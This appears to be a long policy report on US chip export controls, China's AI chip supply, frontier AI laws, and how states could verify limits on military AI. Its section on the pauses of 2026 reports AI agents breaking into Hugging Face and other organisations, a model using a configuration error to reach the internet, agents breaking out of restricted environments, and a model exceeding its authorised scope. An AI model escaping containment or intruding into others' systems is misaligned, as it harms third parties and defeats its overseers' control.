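In early December, congressional leaders agreed to attach three other bills to the annual defence bill, as Eastland, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*, reported. None of them was law yet:

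- The AI Overwatch Act would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China and restrict Chinese companies' remote access to advanced chips abroad. Lau and colleagues described the ban as permanent on 1 December. Eastland reported a few days later that it would last at least 18 months, so negotiators may have weakened it.
- The Match Act would make the government negotiate with allies over chipmaking machines and then impose controls on foreign companies. Negotiators softened a ban on servicing machines already in China, so ASML would need American permission instead.
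- The Chip Security Act would require exported AI chips to have some means of detecting that someone has diverted them.

One way to check a chip's location is to time its replies to a trusted server. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 km in a millisecond. If a chip replies to a server in Kuala Lumpur within 10 milliseconds, the signal has travelled at most 2,000 km there and back, so the chip is within 1,000 km of the server and cannot be in China. A slow reply proves much less, because network congestion can also delay it. CSET's *Tracking AI Chips* examines whether such checks are practical and worth their cost.

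The Chip Security Act does not require this method. A March 2026 version, quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), would also accept "periodic on-site audits". Rehman, who has no legal training, objects that a company could move incriminating equipment before a scheduled visit. That version also gave the Commerce Department up to a year to impose the requirement. Nvidia used to argue that tracking might be technically infeasible. After a scandal over its chief executive's relationship with a suspected Chinese spy, it announced that some foreign cloud companies would have to use its own tracking software.

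### How many chips reach China?

Official records from 2026 show that far fewer chips reached China than Washington approved. By 11 May, BIS had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, but none had shipped. If nearly all were H200s or AMD's equivalent, their total computing capacity exceeded Epoch AI's middle estimate for all the chips smuggled into China by the end of 2025. In July, Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress that "very few" H200s had gone to China, according to *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals* (Quaggin, 2026).

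Kessler had a reason to understate the number, because he was defending a policy that many members of Congress disliked. But Beijing was also limiting shipments. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reports that China began issuing its own import licences case by case in August. American licences allowed some companies up to about 100,000 chips each, but Beijing wanted most of these to stay outside the mainland, while American policy still normally refused sales to Chinese companies' sites in other countries. Hong Kong satisfied both governments because it is outside the mainland but US export law treats it as part of China. That may explain why about 600,000 H200s were reportedly waiting there in November.

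The figure of 600,000 is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts. Nvidia reported selling China $2.4 billion of licensed chips from the H200's generation in the quarter that ended on 25 October, according to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026). At an assumed price of $25,000 each, that is 96,000 chips. Nvidia may not yet have counted most of the chips as sold, or the Hong Kong figure may be too high. Nvidia told investors on 17 November that it had stopped these shipments, but did not explain why.

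The approvals also show how weakly the rules separate military buyers from civilian ones. About 272,000 of the approved chips were for companies that the Pentagon now lists as linked to China's military, according to Business Today's *Trump admin cleared 272,000 AI chips for Chinese tech giants*. Tencent, which got approval for 150,000, was already on the list at the time. The Pentagon added Alibaba, Baidu and BYD in February, removed them, and listed them again in June, after BIS had approved their chips. Being listed does not mean that a company trains models for the army, but once the chips are in China, American officials have little chance of learning who uses them.

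#### Smuggling and rented chips

Known criminal cases account for only a small part of the smuggling Epoch AI estimates. In August 2025 prosecutors charged two Chinese nationals in California with shipping Nvidia chips through Singapore and Malaysia for almost three years. *5G CATS* (2026) reports that in October 2026 the authorities arrested the owner of Earthmade Computer, also in California, over more than $300 million of servers that had allegedly gone to China by the same route with false paperwork. At $45,000 per installed H100, the cost used in the earlier example, $300 million would buy fewer than 7,000 chips, about 1 percent of Epoch AI's middle estimate of 660,000. The servers also held cheaper chips, so the real number may have been higher.

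One press report estimated that $1 billion of Nvidia chips reached restricted countries in the three months to July 2025. That would be a larger trade, but still only about 22,000 H100s at the same price. Investigators in the two California cases had to reconstruct the trade from shipping and payment records months or years later. Undetected smuggling could therefore be much larger than these cases suggest, but there is no way to tell from them how much larger.

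Chinese developers could legally rent chips in foreign data centres instead of importing them. The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips* describes this as a growing workaround in countries such as Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand. A foreign data centre would be a poor place for a secret military project, because the operator could monitor the customer or cut off its access, possibly at the US government's request. But Chinese companies that train their civilian models abroad leave more chips at home for the state to use.

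#### Huawei's production

Huawei designs the Ascend chips, China's best-known alternative to Nvidia's. It does not publish production figures, so outsiders rely on estimates. Kessler told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year. In September 2025 Bloomberg reported that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 of its 910C chips in 2026, roughly twice as many as in 2025, which implies about 300,000 for 2025. On paper a 910C has about 80 percent of an H100's speed, so these estimates are equivalent to between 160,000 and 240,000 H100s for 2025 and about 480,000 for 2026. A shortage of high-bandwidth memory could have prevented Huawei from meeting its 2026 plan.

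Some of Huawei's supply came from abroad. In March 2025 the American think tank CSIS reported, citing government officials, that TSMC had made more than 2 million processor dies for Huawei's Ascend chips. Other companies had placed the orders, and TSMC apparently did not know they were for Huawei. Each Ascend 910C uses two dies, so these would be enough for about a million chips. If the report is right, these orders to one manufacturer gave Huawei more computing capacity than Epoch AI's middle estimate of what smugglers brought in over several years. The United States has since required chip factories to treat many advanced chips as controlled unless they can show otherwise, and the November 2026 rule left them fewer ways to do so.

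### What the lag in open models shows

In May 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models were four months behind the best models overall. In July the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, estimated a lag of four to seven months on cyber tasks. Many of the leading open models are Chinese, so people often cite these estimates as evidence about the export controls.

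Nobody knows how far behind Chinese developers would have been without the controls, so the estimates do not show the controls' effect. The developers might have caught up, or lagged just as far behind for lack of experience. They can also train their models on the answers of American ones, which lets them copy some abilities with far less computing power than it took to create them. And some of their best-known models were trained on chips that Nvidia could lawfully sell to China at the time. DeepSeek said it trained its V3 model in about two months on 2,048 H800s, which the United States allowed Nvidia to sell to China until late 2023.

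Release dates also distort the comparison. If an American company uses a model internally for six months before releasing it, and a Chinese company matches the released model four months later, the real gap between them is ten months. The gap would be smaller if the Chinese company had also held its model back.

The estimates also do not cover any classified Chinese programme. Such a programme might have better chips and data than any company, or it might have trouble recruiting good researchers. But an army can download the best open model and run it on its own computers, so China's armed forces should be no more than about four to seven months behind the best released models on these tests, even if they have trained nothing themselves.

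### Are the controls working?

The argument that export controls limit a rival state relies mainly on the quantity of chips it can get. Before the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, Allen (2025), a CSIS analyst, defended the ban on chip sales by considering what would probably have happened without it. That is the right comparison, though nobody can observe the alternative. There is good evidence that Chinese companies want more American chips than they can get. Alibaba applied to buy about 950,000 in 2026, and Washington approved 75,000. Companies sometimes ask for more than they need because they expect a cut, but Alibaba is unlikely to have asked for so many if Huawei could have supplied them. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not a shortage of money.

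A shortage of chips also limits how widely a state can use a model. A government with a fifth of its rival's chips can run roughly a fifth as many copies of a similar model, which matters if it wants thousands of AI agents to search for weaknesses in foreign networks. Developers also need chips for the experiments that lead to the next model. A state might therefore match its rival's best model once and then struggle to use its own model widely or improve it quickly.

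Critics reply that the controls help China's chip industry in the long run. CSIS's *China’s Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls* concludes that the controls have made limited progress in constraining China's AI but have clearly accelerated its drive to make its own chips. Chinese factories that once bought the best foreign machines now have a reason to help domestic suppliers improve. Beijing's restrictions on H200 imports support this argument, since a government desperate for chips would have let them in. But China adopted a policy of building a complete domestic chip industry in 2014, eight years before the main controls, so it would probably have subsidised the industry anyway.

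Better algorithms also weaken the controls. But American developers can use many of the same improvements on far more chips, so better algorithms help China reach a given level of capability more than they help it take the lead.

Export controls are better at limiting a whole country than a single project. Epoch AI's figures for smuggling imply that China had roughly 2 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. A secret programme with 100,000, enough for the training run in the earlier example, would take about 5 percent of that total. A programme four times as large would take 20 percent, and other users would notice. The government could give its own programme the best chips and leave companies to compete for the rest. Controls tight enough to make commercial AI in China scarce and expensive might therefore barely affect a classified project until it became very large or had to run its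 models at scale.

### The Toshiba machine tool sale

The United States and its allies had similar difficulties during the Cold War, when they tried to keep military technology from the Soviet Union. They agreed on lists of restricted goods through CoCom, a committee in Paris. CoCom was not based on a treaty, and each member enforced the lists under its own laws.

Between 1982 and 1984 Toshiba Machine, a Japanese company half owned by the electronics group Toshiba, sent eight large milling machines to the Soviet Union. Four of them could move along nine axes at once, and a shipyard in Leningrad used them to make submarine propellers. Accurately shaped propellers are quieter, which makes submarines harder to detect. Kongsberg, a state-owned Norwegian arms company, supplied the computers that controlled the machines. To get export licences, Toshiba Machine told Japanese officials it was selling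 a simpler model.

In December 1985 a former employee of a Japanese trading company involved in the sale reported it to CoCom. Japan's trade ministry questioned Toshiba Machine and accepted its denial. American officials kept pressing, and Japanese police raided the company in April 1987, more than four years after the first delivery. A Tokyo court gave two managers suspended sentences and fined the company about $16,000. The political penalties were much heavier. The chairman and president of Toshiba resigned, and Congress banned Toshiba Machine's products from the United States for three years.

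It is still unclear how much the machines helped the Soviet navy. Its submarines became quieter in the 1980s, but some of the improvement came before the machines could have had any effect. John Walker, an American naval officer who spied for Moscow, had helped the Soviets learn how easily the Americans could hear their submarines. Norwegian investigators also found that companies in other Western countries had sold the Soviet Union advanced machine tools. As with the lag in Chinese AI models, nobody can observe what would have happened without the sale.

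Like today's chip smuggling, the Toshiba case involved false paperwork and intermediaries, and enforcement depended on allies who had less interest in it than Washington did. The main difference is that a few milling machines could make propellers for decades, so one successful sale did lasting damage. A frontier AI programme needs at least tens of thousands of chips, and newer chips outperform them within a few years. Export controls on AI chips can therefore slow a rival down even if many shipments get through, as long as they stop or deter enough of the rest.

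### The controlling state's own military

Export controls restrict sales to other countries and foreigners, so an American company does not need an export licence to deliver a million chips to the Pentagon or to train a classified model for it. The January 2026 conditions for H200 sales even protect American supply, because the seller must certify that exports will not delay any order from a customer in the United States, which could in principle be a defence contractor. If the controls worked perfectly, China would have fewer chips, but the United States could still run as large a secret programme as Congress would fund.

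China can use export controls too. It supplies most of the world's rare earth magnets, which are used in missiles and aircraft as well as ordinary electronics. It has restricted exports of them in response to American measures. In July 2025 the United States dropped its licence requirement for chip design software after China agreed to resume licensing magnet exports to American companies. The deal did not limit either country's military AI.

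## Have laws and licences slowed frontier development?

AI laws have probably delayed frontier models very little so far. No law in the United States or the European Union requires developers to get permission before training one. The clearest interruptions of 2026 came when companies stopped their own work after their AI agents escaped from tests.

### Reporting, auditing and licensing

Reporting rules require a developer to give an authority or the public information about a model, such as how it was tested or what went wrong after release. Auditing rules require the developer to let an outsider check those claims. Under both, the developer can still start a training run whenever it likes, whereas a licensing rule makes it wait for approval from an authority that can refuse.

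The EU and California already require reports. The EU can also test models itself, but no US federal law requires outside audits. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, an American non-profit, supports requiring such audits for all frontier developers, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026).

China comes closest to licensing. Under its 2023 rules on generative AI, a company must pass a security assessment and register before offering many kinds of chatbot to the public. But the rules do not cover models that developers do not offer to the public, so a military laboratory would not need to apply.

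### What 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ FLOP trigger

The EU AI Act requires a developer to notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will pass 10²⁵ FLOP. Unless the developer successfully argues that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk, it must meet extra duties on testing, risk reduction, incident reporting and security. The Commission can also impose these duties on a smaller model that it considers equally risky.

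The Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce the rules for general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate models, order corrections and impose fines (Help Net Security, *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope*, 2026). The maximum fine is €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The office can also restrict a model's access to the European market (Stan, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, 2026). Losing that access is a serious threat to a company with European customers, but a developer with no plans to sell in Europe can ignore it.

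California's SB 53 applies to developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) notes that President Biden's revoked executive order on AI used the same figure for its reporting rule. Under SB 53, these developers must publish a report when they release a new frontier model. They must tell the state's emergency office about critical safety incidents within 15 days, or tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. Those with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. Each violation can bring a fine of up to $1 million, but the act does not let any official stop a training run or block a release.

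Both laws use compute to decide which models need closer attention, and leave the harder judgments for later. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) defends this approach, describing training compute as a "very imperfect proxy" for risk that is useful as a first filter but not as the basis for high-stakes decisions.

### How a training licence would work

Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals for international AI agreements, four of which set compute thresholds. Two of the four include a licence: *A Narrow Path* (2025), by Andrea Miotti and colleagues, and *Keep the Future Human* (2025), by the physicist Anthony Aguirre. Both would regulate training above 10²⁵ FLOP and prohibit it above 10²⁷ FLOP, only twice the size of the run in the earlier example.

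Miotti founded the campaign group ControlAI, which also proposes a licence for any data centre that can perform more than 10¹⁷ operations a second, the capacity of only about 100 H100 chips. The operator would have to track its hardware and check who its customers are, so an unlicensed developer would struggle to find anywhere to train. A business that builds on an approved model would need a licence too, but would get it automatically unless it made the model significantly more capable.

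Under Aguirre's proposal, a US company planning a training run of 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP would have to register it with a federal agency. If the model was likely to combine strong autonomy, broad abilities and expert-level intelligence, a national authority would also have to approve the company's safety and security plan before training began. Koopmanschap and Barten class Aguirre's rule for runs above 10²⁵ FLOP as licensing, but size alone would trigger only registration. The authority would have to decide from a forecast, because the model could not be tested before it was trained.

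Aguirre would enforce his rules partly through the chips. A cluster capable of 10¹⁸ operations a second, or about 1,000 H100s, would need regular permission from a remote "governor" to keep computing, so training would halt if the permission stopped arriving.

American politicians are discussing milder measures, most of which concern a model's release:

- Senate negotiators have drafted a bill that would let the government block unsafe models and would override state AI laws, as Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reports.
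- Anthropic's draft bill would let the Commerce Department ask a federal judge to halt a model. The model would have to pose a foreseeable, near-term risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026).
- Representative Pramila Jayapal wants AI companies to obtain public charters, as banks do, and high-risk systems to get federal approval before release. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026) points out that her framework is not yet a bill and does not define "AI company".

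The new Democratic majorities in Congress and some Republicans want rules for frontier developers, but President Trump has resisted anything that might hinder the industry. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes the scope and timing of any new law as uncertain. Lau and colleagues think the states may move faster, since Democrats also won full control of six more state governments.

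### Would the military need a licence?

A state can require every company to get a licence and still let its own armed forces train any model without one, just as the United States licensed civilian reactors but not its nuclear weapons plants. A legislature could make the defence ministry apply as well, but to block a project, the licensing authority would have to refuse a more powerful part of the same government, and a president or prime minister might overrule it.

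Aguirre's chip controls have the same weakness, because a government that runs the "governor" can approve its own requests. He recognises that domestic law is not enough and also wants "agreements between governments to stop themselves".

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) predicts that licensing, together with the difficulty of getting enough compute, would discourage secret training runs. This is plausible for companies, which need customers and usually rent or buy chips openly, but much less so for a state that can pay for its own data centre from a classified budget.

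Licensing would still affect military AI as long as armed forces get their frontier models from companies, unless a legislature exempted contractors.

### How better algorithms erode a threshold

Suppose a capability takes 10²⁶ FLOP to train today. If better algorithms make the compute it needs fall threefold a year, then after two years it needs

10²⁶ ÷ 3² ≈ 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

If the compute falls sixfold a year, the figure is

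10²⁶ ÷ 6² ≈ 2.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

At the slower rate, the model would fall well below California's threshold but stay just above the EU's. At the faster rate, it would fall below both. The hardware would also be easier to hide. On 10,000 H100s running at 40 percent of their peak speed, the original run takes about 290 days, while the faster rate's run of 2.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP takes about eight.

The published estimates differ widely, and the uncertainty grows with each year:

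| Evidence | Yearly improvement | Compute needed after two years, starting from 10²⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 231 language models, 2012 to 2023 | 2.7 times (1.8 to 6.3) | 1.4 × 10²⁵ (2.5 × 10²⁴ to 3.1 × 10²⁵) |
| Cost of running open-weight models | 3.2 times (1.5 to 6.8) | 9.6 × 10²⁴ (2.2 × 10²⁴ to 4.2 × 10²⁵) |
| Range in the *International AI Safety Report* | 2 to 6 times | 2.8 × 10²⁴ to 2.5 × 10²⁵ |
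| Pairs of models with similar ability | 10 times (2 to 400) | 10²⁴ (6 × 10²⁰ to 2.5 × 10²⁵) |

The top two rows use estimates collected in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026). The first is based on a finding that the compute needed for a given performance halved every 8.4 months. The second measures the cost of running models, adjusted for cheaper hardware, so it is only indirect evidence about training. The third is Bengio and colleagues' range. The last comes from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which warns that its method of comparing individual models is quite unreliable.

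Threefold is therefore a reasonable middle assumption, and sixfold is possible. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) cites an estimate of about sixfold but conservatively uses threefold in its own calculation.

Algorithmic improvements have also been less even than a steady yearly rate implies. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes 72 percent of the measured gains, on a logarithmic scale, to one change, the switch from an older design called the LSTM to the Transformer. The gains were much larger in big training runs. At 10¹⁶ FLOP, a tiny run by today's standards, a decade of progress may have improved efficiency only about 20 times, compared with thousands of times at the frontier. A small secret programme might therefore benefit less from new algorithms than the averages suggest.

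Bengio and colleagues report that the compute used for the largest models grows about fivefold a year, which would move the frontier from 10²⁶ FLOP to 2.5 × 10²⁷ in two years. A programme that stayed just below a fixed threshold would therefore fall further behind the frontier. This is reassuring if the danger lies in being ahead of everyone else, but not if a particular capability, such as designing a pathogen, is dangerous whenever someone first gets it cheaply.

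Regulators can lower their compute thresholds to keep up with efficiency gains. *Taking control* (2023) assigns this task to a proposed international agency, and under the AI Act the Commission can adjust the EU's threshold. But a lower threshold covers more developers and smaller data centres, which are harder to find. Aguirre admits that a compute limit may not stay useful for very long if efficiency improves as fast for the most capable models as it has for image recognition, where the compute needed has fallen by a factor of about 2.5 each year.

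#### Later training and longer answers

Developers often follow the main training run with reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and learns from the attempts that succeed. The EU and California count this later training towards their thresholds, so a developer cannot stay below them by moving training out of the main run.

Neither threshold includes the computing a finished model uses to answer questions. One rough estimate is that, in mathematics and coding, using 100,000 to a million times the most efficient amount of computing on each answer can make up for 1,000 to 10,000 times less training compute. A company with millions of customers could not afford that for ordinary questions, but an intelligence agency with a few very important problems might. The agency would still need a lot of chips, but not a training run large enough to trigger either law.

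The Carnegie Endowment (2025) proposes regulating companies by their annual spending on AI research or computing instead of by the size of each model. Better algorithms do not automatically reduce that spending, so a spending threshold should stay useful for longer than one based on model size. It could also cover a contractor that never releases its models. But a state could exempt its own laboratories from a spending threshold just as easily as from a compute threshold.

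### Have the new laws delayed any model?

The EU's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in August 2026. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives the date as 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. Some requests went to developers and concerned the safety and security of their models. Others went to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data. The office can fine a company for a misleading answer, and can evaluate the model if the answers are not good enough.

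There is no public evidence that these requests have delayed a model, though four months is a short time and a company that quietly postponed a European launch might not explain why. Even a postponed launch would not necessarily slow development. In spring 2023, an order from Italy's data protection authority led OpenAI to take ChatGPT offline in Italy for about four weeks. The order protected people in Italy but did not forbid OpenAI to build its next model in California.

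The American state laws have had even less opportunity to cause delays. SB 53 took effect in January 2026 and has no approval stage, and New York's RAISE Act does not take effect until January 2027.

The US government's June 2026 order on foreign access led Anthropic to suspend two frontier models. But the order relied on export controls, not an AI safety law, and Anthropic had already trained the models. The order shows that a government can act within days when it thinks national security is at stake, even without a licensing system.

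### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI paused some of its reinforcement learning for two weeks and delayed its largest planned run until 28 August after its agents broke into Hugging Face in July. Anthropic stopped its outside cyber evaluations and paused its riskier reinforcement learning for several weeks after it found that its models had broken into other organisations.

OpenAI paused training again in September, when a research model used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. The company had teams of agents try to break out of their restricted environments, and the agents found previously unknown software flaws. OpenAI fixed the flaws and resumed training on 1 October after 11 days, according to ANI's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

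Eleven days is about 8 percent of the 145-day training run in the earlier example. If algorithms improve threefold a year, they improve by only about 3 percent in that time. The pause may have made OpenAI's research much safer, but it can hardly have delayed the next generation of models.

OpenAI alone decided when to restart training, and disclosed the decision three weeks later, on 23 October. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that two outside evaluators, METR and Redwood Research, had found further weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems earlier in the year. OpenAI said it had fixed those that affected its production safeguards, but the evaluators had not checked the fixes. A licensing authority could have required that check before training resumed.

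In late September the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. In internal tests the model had not reliably kept to what it was authorised to do. This delayed public access for longer than the training pause did, but the model already existed. A company can keep using an unreleased model in its own research, so cancelling a release may delay public access much more than it slows frontier development.

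#### Promises without penalties

Anthropic used to promise that it would pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. In February 2026 it dropped this commitment for cases where it lacks a significant lead over its competitors. A company that stops alone may be overtaken by a less careful one. The August pause shows that Anthropic will still stop some work, but outsiders cannot count on it to do so when a rival is close behind.

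The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six companies signed on 29 September, might have eased that problem by applying to most of the leading American developers at once. The companies agreed to monitor their models, maintain internal safety teams, hire external auditors and have independent board committees review the results, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). These commitments do not limit the size of the models a company may train or apply to government laboratories.

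President Trump called the accord "morally binding", but Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) notes that it has no formal means of enforcement. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that on 3 December the companies agreed to hire their auditors by the end of the month and to have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027. The accord therefore cannot explain the summer pauses, and it is too early to know whether an auditor will cause a pause.

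### Law, liability, company policy or supply?

Company policy best explains the 2026 pauses, because the companies stopped when their own controls failed and restarted when they were satisfied with the repairs. But large developers also have a legal reason to follow their policies, since SB 53 allows penalties for breaking their own published safety plans. The legal risk is small, because a developer can rewrite its plan as long as it publishes the change and its reasons within 30 days.

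Fear of liability probably mattered too. A company whose agents break into other people's computers may face lawsuits, and the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, has opened an investigation into several leading AI companies. OpenAI said it paused for security reasons, but it would have had little incentive to publicise its legal worries. Without internal documents, outsiders cannot tell how much each motive contributed.

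Liability would put much less pressure on a military programme. In *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), the US Supreme Court largely protected contractors from state lawsuits over the design of military equipment. The protection applies only if the government approved reasonably precise specifications and the contractor followed them and warned the government of any dangers that only the contractor knew about. People also usually cannot sue the federal government for harm its forces cause in wartime combat.

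A shortage of chips or data centres can delay a developer for longer than any of the 2026 pauses, however good its safety record is. Governments can create such shortages by law, as the United States has tried to do to China with its chip controls. Those controls have probably slowed some frontier developers more than any AI safety law has, though nobody can measure by how much.

A shortage of chips or electricity can delay a military laboratory as well as a company, although a state can give its own laboratory priority. A company's decision to pause can also delay the armed forces that buy its models, since they too have to wait for the next version. A state that trained its own models would avoid that delay and would have to decide for itself when to stop.

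## Could states verify limits on each other's military AI?

States could not yet verify a limit on each other's military AI with much confidence. Inspectors, spies and whistleblowers could start work soon after an agreement, but the devices that would show what a data centre's chips are doing are mostly prototypes or proposals.

Suppose the United States and China agreed not to train any model with more than 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, the size of the run in the earlier example, and applied the limit to their armed forces too. Each government would have to check that the other's declared data centres complied with the agreement, and that the other had no large undeclared ones. *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, by Mauricio Baker of RAND and his co-authors, divides the problem this way.

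### Checking declared data centres

At a declared site, inspectors can treat computing time like money in an audit. The operator lists every job the chips did, and the inspectors check the list. They then work out whether the time left over would be enough for a forbidden run. A site with 100,000 H100s has 876 million chip-hours in a year, and a run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP takes about 347 million. If the inspectors can account for 95 percent of the year, the remaining 44 million chip-hours are enough for

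(44 ÷ 347) × 5 × 10²⁶ ≈ 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

A cheating state could therefore hide a run six times larger than the EU's threshold, but would need about eight years of leftover time to reach the agreed limit. With ten such sites and a way to spread one run across them, it would need less than a year.

The operator could also lie about what a job was. To guard against this, a developer could save copies of its partly trained model at regular intervals and give the inspectors a digital fingerprint of each copy, so that it cannot alter the copies later. The inspectors would then repeat the training for some randomly chosen intervals and check whether they get the same result. If 1 percent of the intervals are false, 300 random checks have a 95 percent chance of catching at least one. In a run divided into 100,000 intervals, those checks would repeat only 0.3 percent of the computing.

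Researchers have tried versions of this method on small language models, but not against a government trying to defeat it. Even when nobody is cheating, chips can produce slightly different results when they repeat a calculation, so inspectors have to tolerate small mismatches, which a cheat could exploit.

### Checking for undeclared ones

Satellites can find many large data centres, but *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* recommends tracking chips rather than relying on finding buildings. Inspectors would count the chips at declared sites, install cameras to check that nobody removed any, and record new chips as they left the factory. A missing batch would be a warning even if nobody knew where it had gone.

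Inspectors could start counting chips immediately if governments let them in, since this requires no new technology. But the first count would be incomplete, because roughly a million chips are already untraced. The gap would close only as those chips wore out or became obsolete.

### Six layers of evidence

Baker and his co-authors describe six methods of verification, which they call layers because each should provide evidence even if another fails. Three use hardware:

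- **Security features inside the chips** could keep a protected record of the programs that the chips run. This might leave the smallest margin of error, but each side would have to trust the chips' maker. In July 2025 Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia over alleged back doors in its H20 chip, which the company denied having installed.
- **Network taps** would copy the data passing between chips, so that software could compare it with the declared work. Chips that train a model together exchange far more data than chips that answer separate questions.
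- **Sensors outside the chips** would measure things such as power use. Inspectors could estimate how much computing the site had done, then compare this with the jobs they had confirmed by repeating samples.

The other three rely on people: whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and ordinary intelligence work by each government.

| Method | What exists | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
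| Features inside chips | Commercial chips that run only approved software or protect data in use | A version that can withstand a hostile government that owns the chip |
| Network taps | Ordinary equipment for copying network traffic | Devices that both sides trust, and proven software to analyse the data |
| Outside sensors | Power meters, and small experiments in repeating training | Reliable estimates of how much computing a site has done |
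| Whistleblower programmes | Working schemes in finance and other fields | Protection that covers classified AI work |
| Interviews | Legal precedents in arms control | A reliable way to tell when someone is lying |
| National intelligence | Agencies already doing similar work | Evidence that other countries can check for themselves |

The methods that rely on people are the closest to ready, but nobody knows how well they would work. If 500 people know about a violation and each has a 0.5 percent chance of reporting it in a given year, the chance that at least one reports it is about 92 percent. If the state lets only 50 people understand the whole project, the chance falls to 22 percent. These figures also assume that employees decide independently, but real employees share the same fears and loyalties.

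Baker and his co-authors found plausible answers to every technical problem they identified, and think each layer could eventually verify an agreement alone. That is encouraging, but they are judging designs that engineers mostly haven't built. Baker and his co-authors expect states to be able to get around the hardware methods until there has been much more research and testing.

### Limits on research

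A cap on training would not stop researchers from finding better algorithms, which would make each permitted run more powerful. Aaron Scher's *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* therefore considers how to verify limits on the research itself. Scher works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American group that wants governments to halt work towards superintelligence. Of the paper's 28 mechanisms, eight deal with covert projects, twelve with declared organisations and five with the use of declared chips. The remaining three would stop dangerous models and methods from spreading. Scher marks five mechanisms as not really verification. One of these is having national leaders announce that taking part in a covert project is a serious offence.

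Several of the mechanisms already exist in other fields. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has kept full-time inspectors at every American nuclear power plant since 1978. The Securities and Exchange Commission, which polices financial markets, pays whistleblowers between 10 and 30 percent of the penalties it collects, and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. Scher also suggests offering asylum to whistleblowers and their families, which would probably matter more than money to someone in a closed country's military laboratory.

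Other verification methods need development. AI tools already review software for bugs, and a similar tool could look for forbidden research without showing the code to foreign inspectors. But the inspectors would have to know that the tool had checked all the code and that nobody had manipulated its results. Lie detectors are another possible method. The CIA and NSA use them on their own staff, but scientists have not established that they are reliable for screening.

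Small experiments are the main obstacle to verification. Scher cites a finding that about half of the algorithmic innovations in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 needed fewer than eight H100 chips to develop. No known method could find every group of eight chips in the world. But researchers need larger computers to learn whether an idea still works at scale, so inspectors would have a better chance of detecting the work at that stage.

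Scher guesses that a ban would cut frontier AI research to between 1 and 10 percent of its previous level, partly because people would fear prosecution. That fear could plausibly deter companies and universities, but a military laboratory whose government orders it to break the agreement has little reason to fear prosecution at home.

### Secrets inside a military data centre

If an agreement exempts military data centres, a state can comply everywhere else and still train its largest model in one of them. If the agreement covers them, foreign inspectors may learn how much computing power the armed forces have, what they use it for and where an attack would do the most damage.

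One compromise would let each side keep a fixed number of chips in closed military sites. With an allowance of 10,000 H100s, a training run at the agreed limit would take about four years. But armed forces also need chips to use their models, and might demand many more. Inspectors would also need a reliable count of the chips everywhere else, because a state could otherwise hide extra ones in the closed sites.

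#### Shielded inspections

Arms inspections have often let the host country cover sensitive equipment to protect its secrets. New START, a US-Russian treaty that expired in February 2026, allowed each side up to 18 inspections a year. Inspectors could count the warheads on a missile while covers hid the warheads' design.

The Chemical Weapons Convention goes further by letting a member request a short-notice inspection of any site in another member's territory. The host cannot refuse, though it may shroud equipment and log off its computers before the inspectors enter. Scher notes that no state has ever used this right. The precedent is also less helpful for data centres, because inspectors there would need to examine the computers themselves.

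Inspectors can still learn a lot from the hardware alone. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* proposes limiting how fast data can enter and leave small groups of chips. A group of 128 chips, for example, could have fast internal connections but a slow connection to everything else. The slow connection could carry text answers but would be too slow for ordinary large training runs. Inspectors could check the cables and network equipment without reading any of the army's code.

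Working alone for a year, a group of 128 H100s could perform

128 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 31.5 million ≈ 1.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

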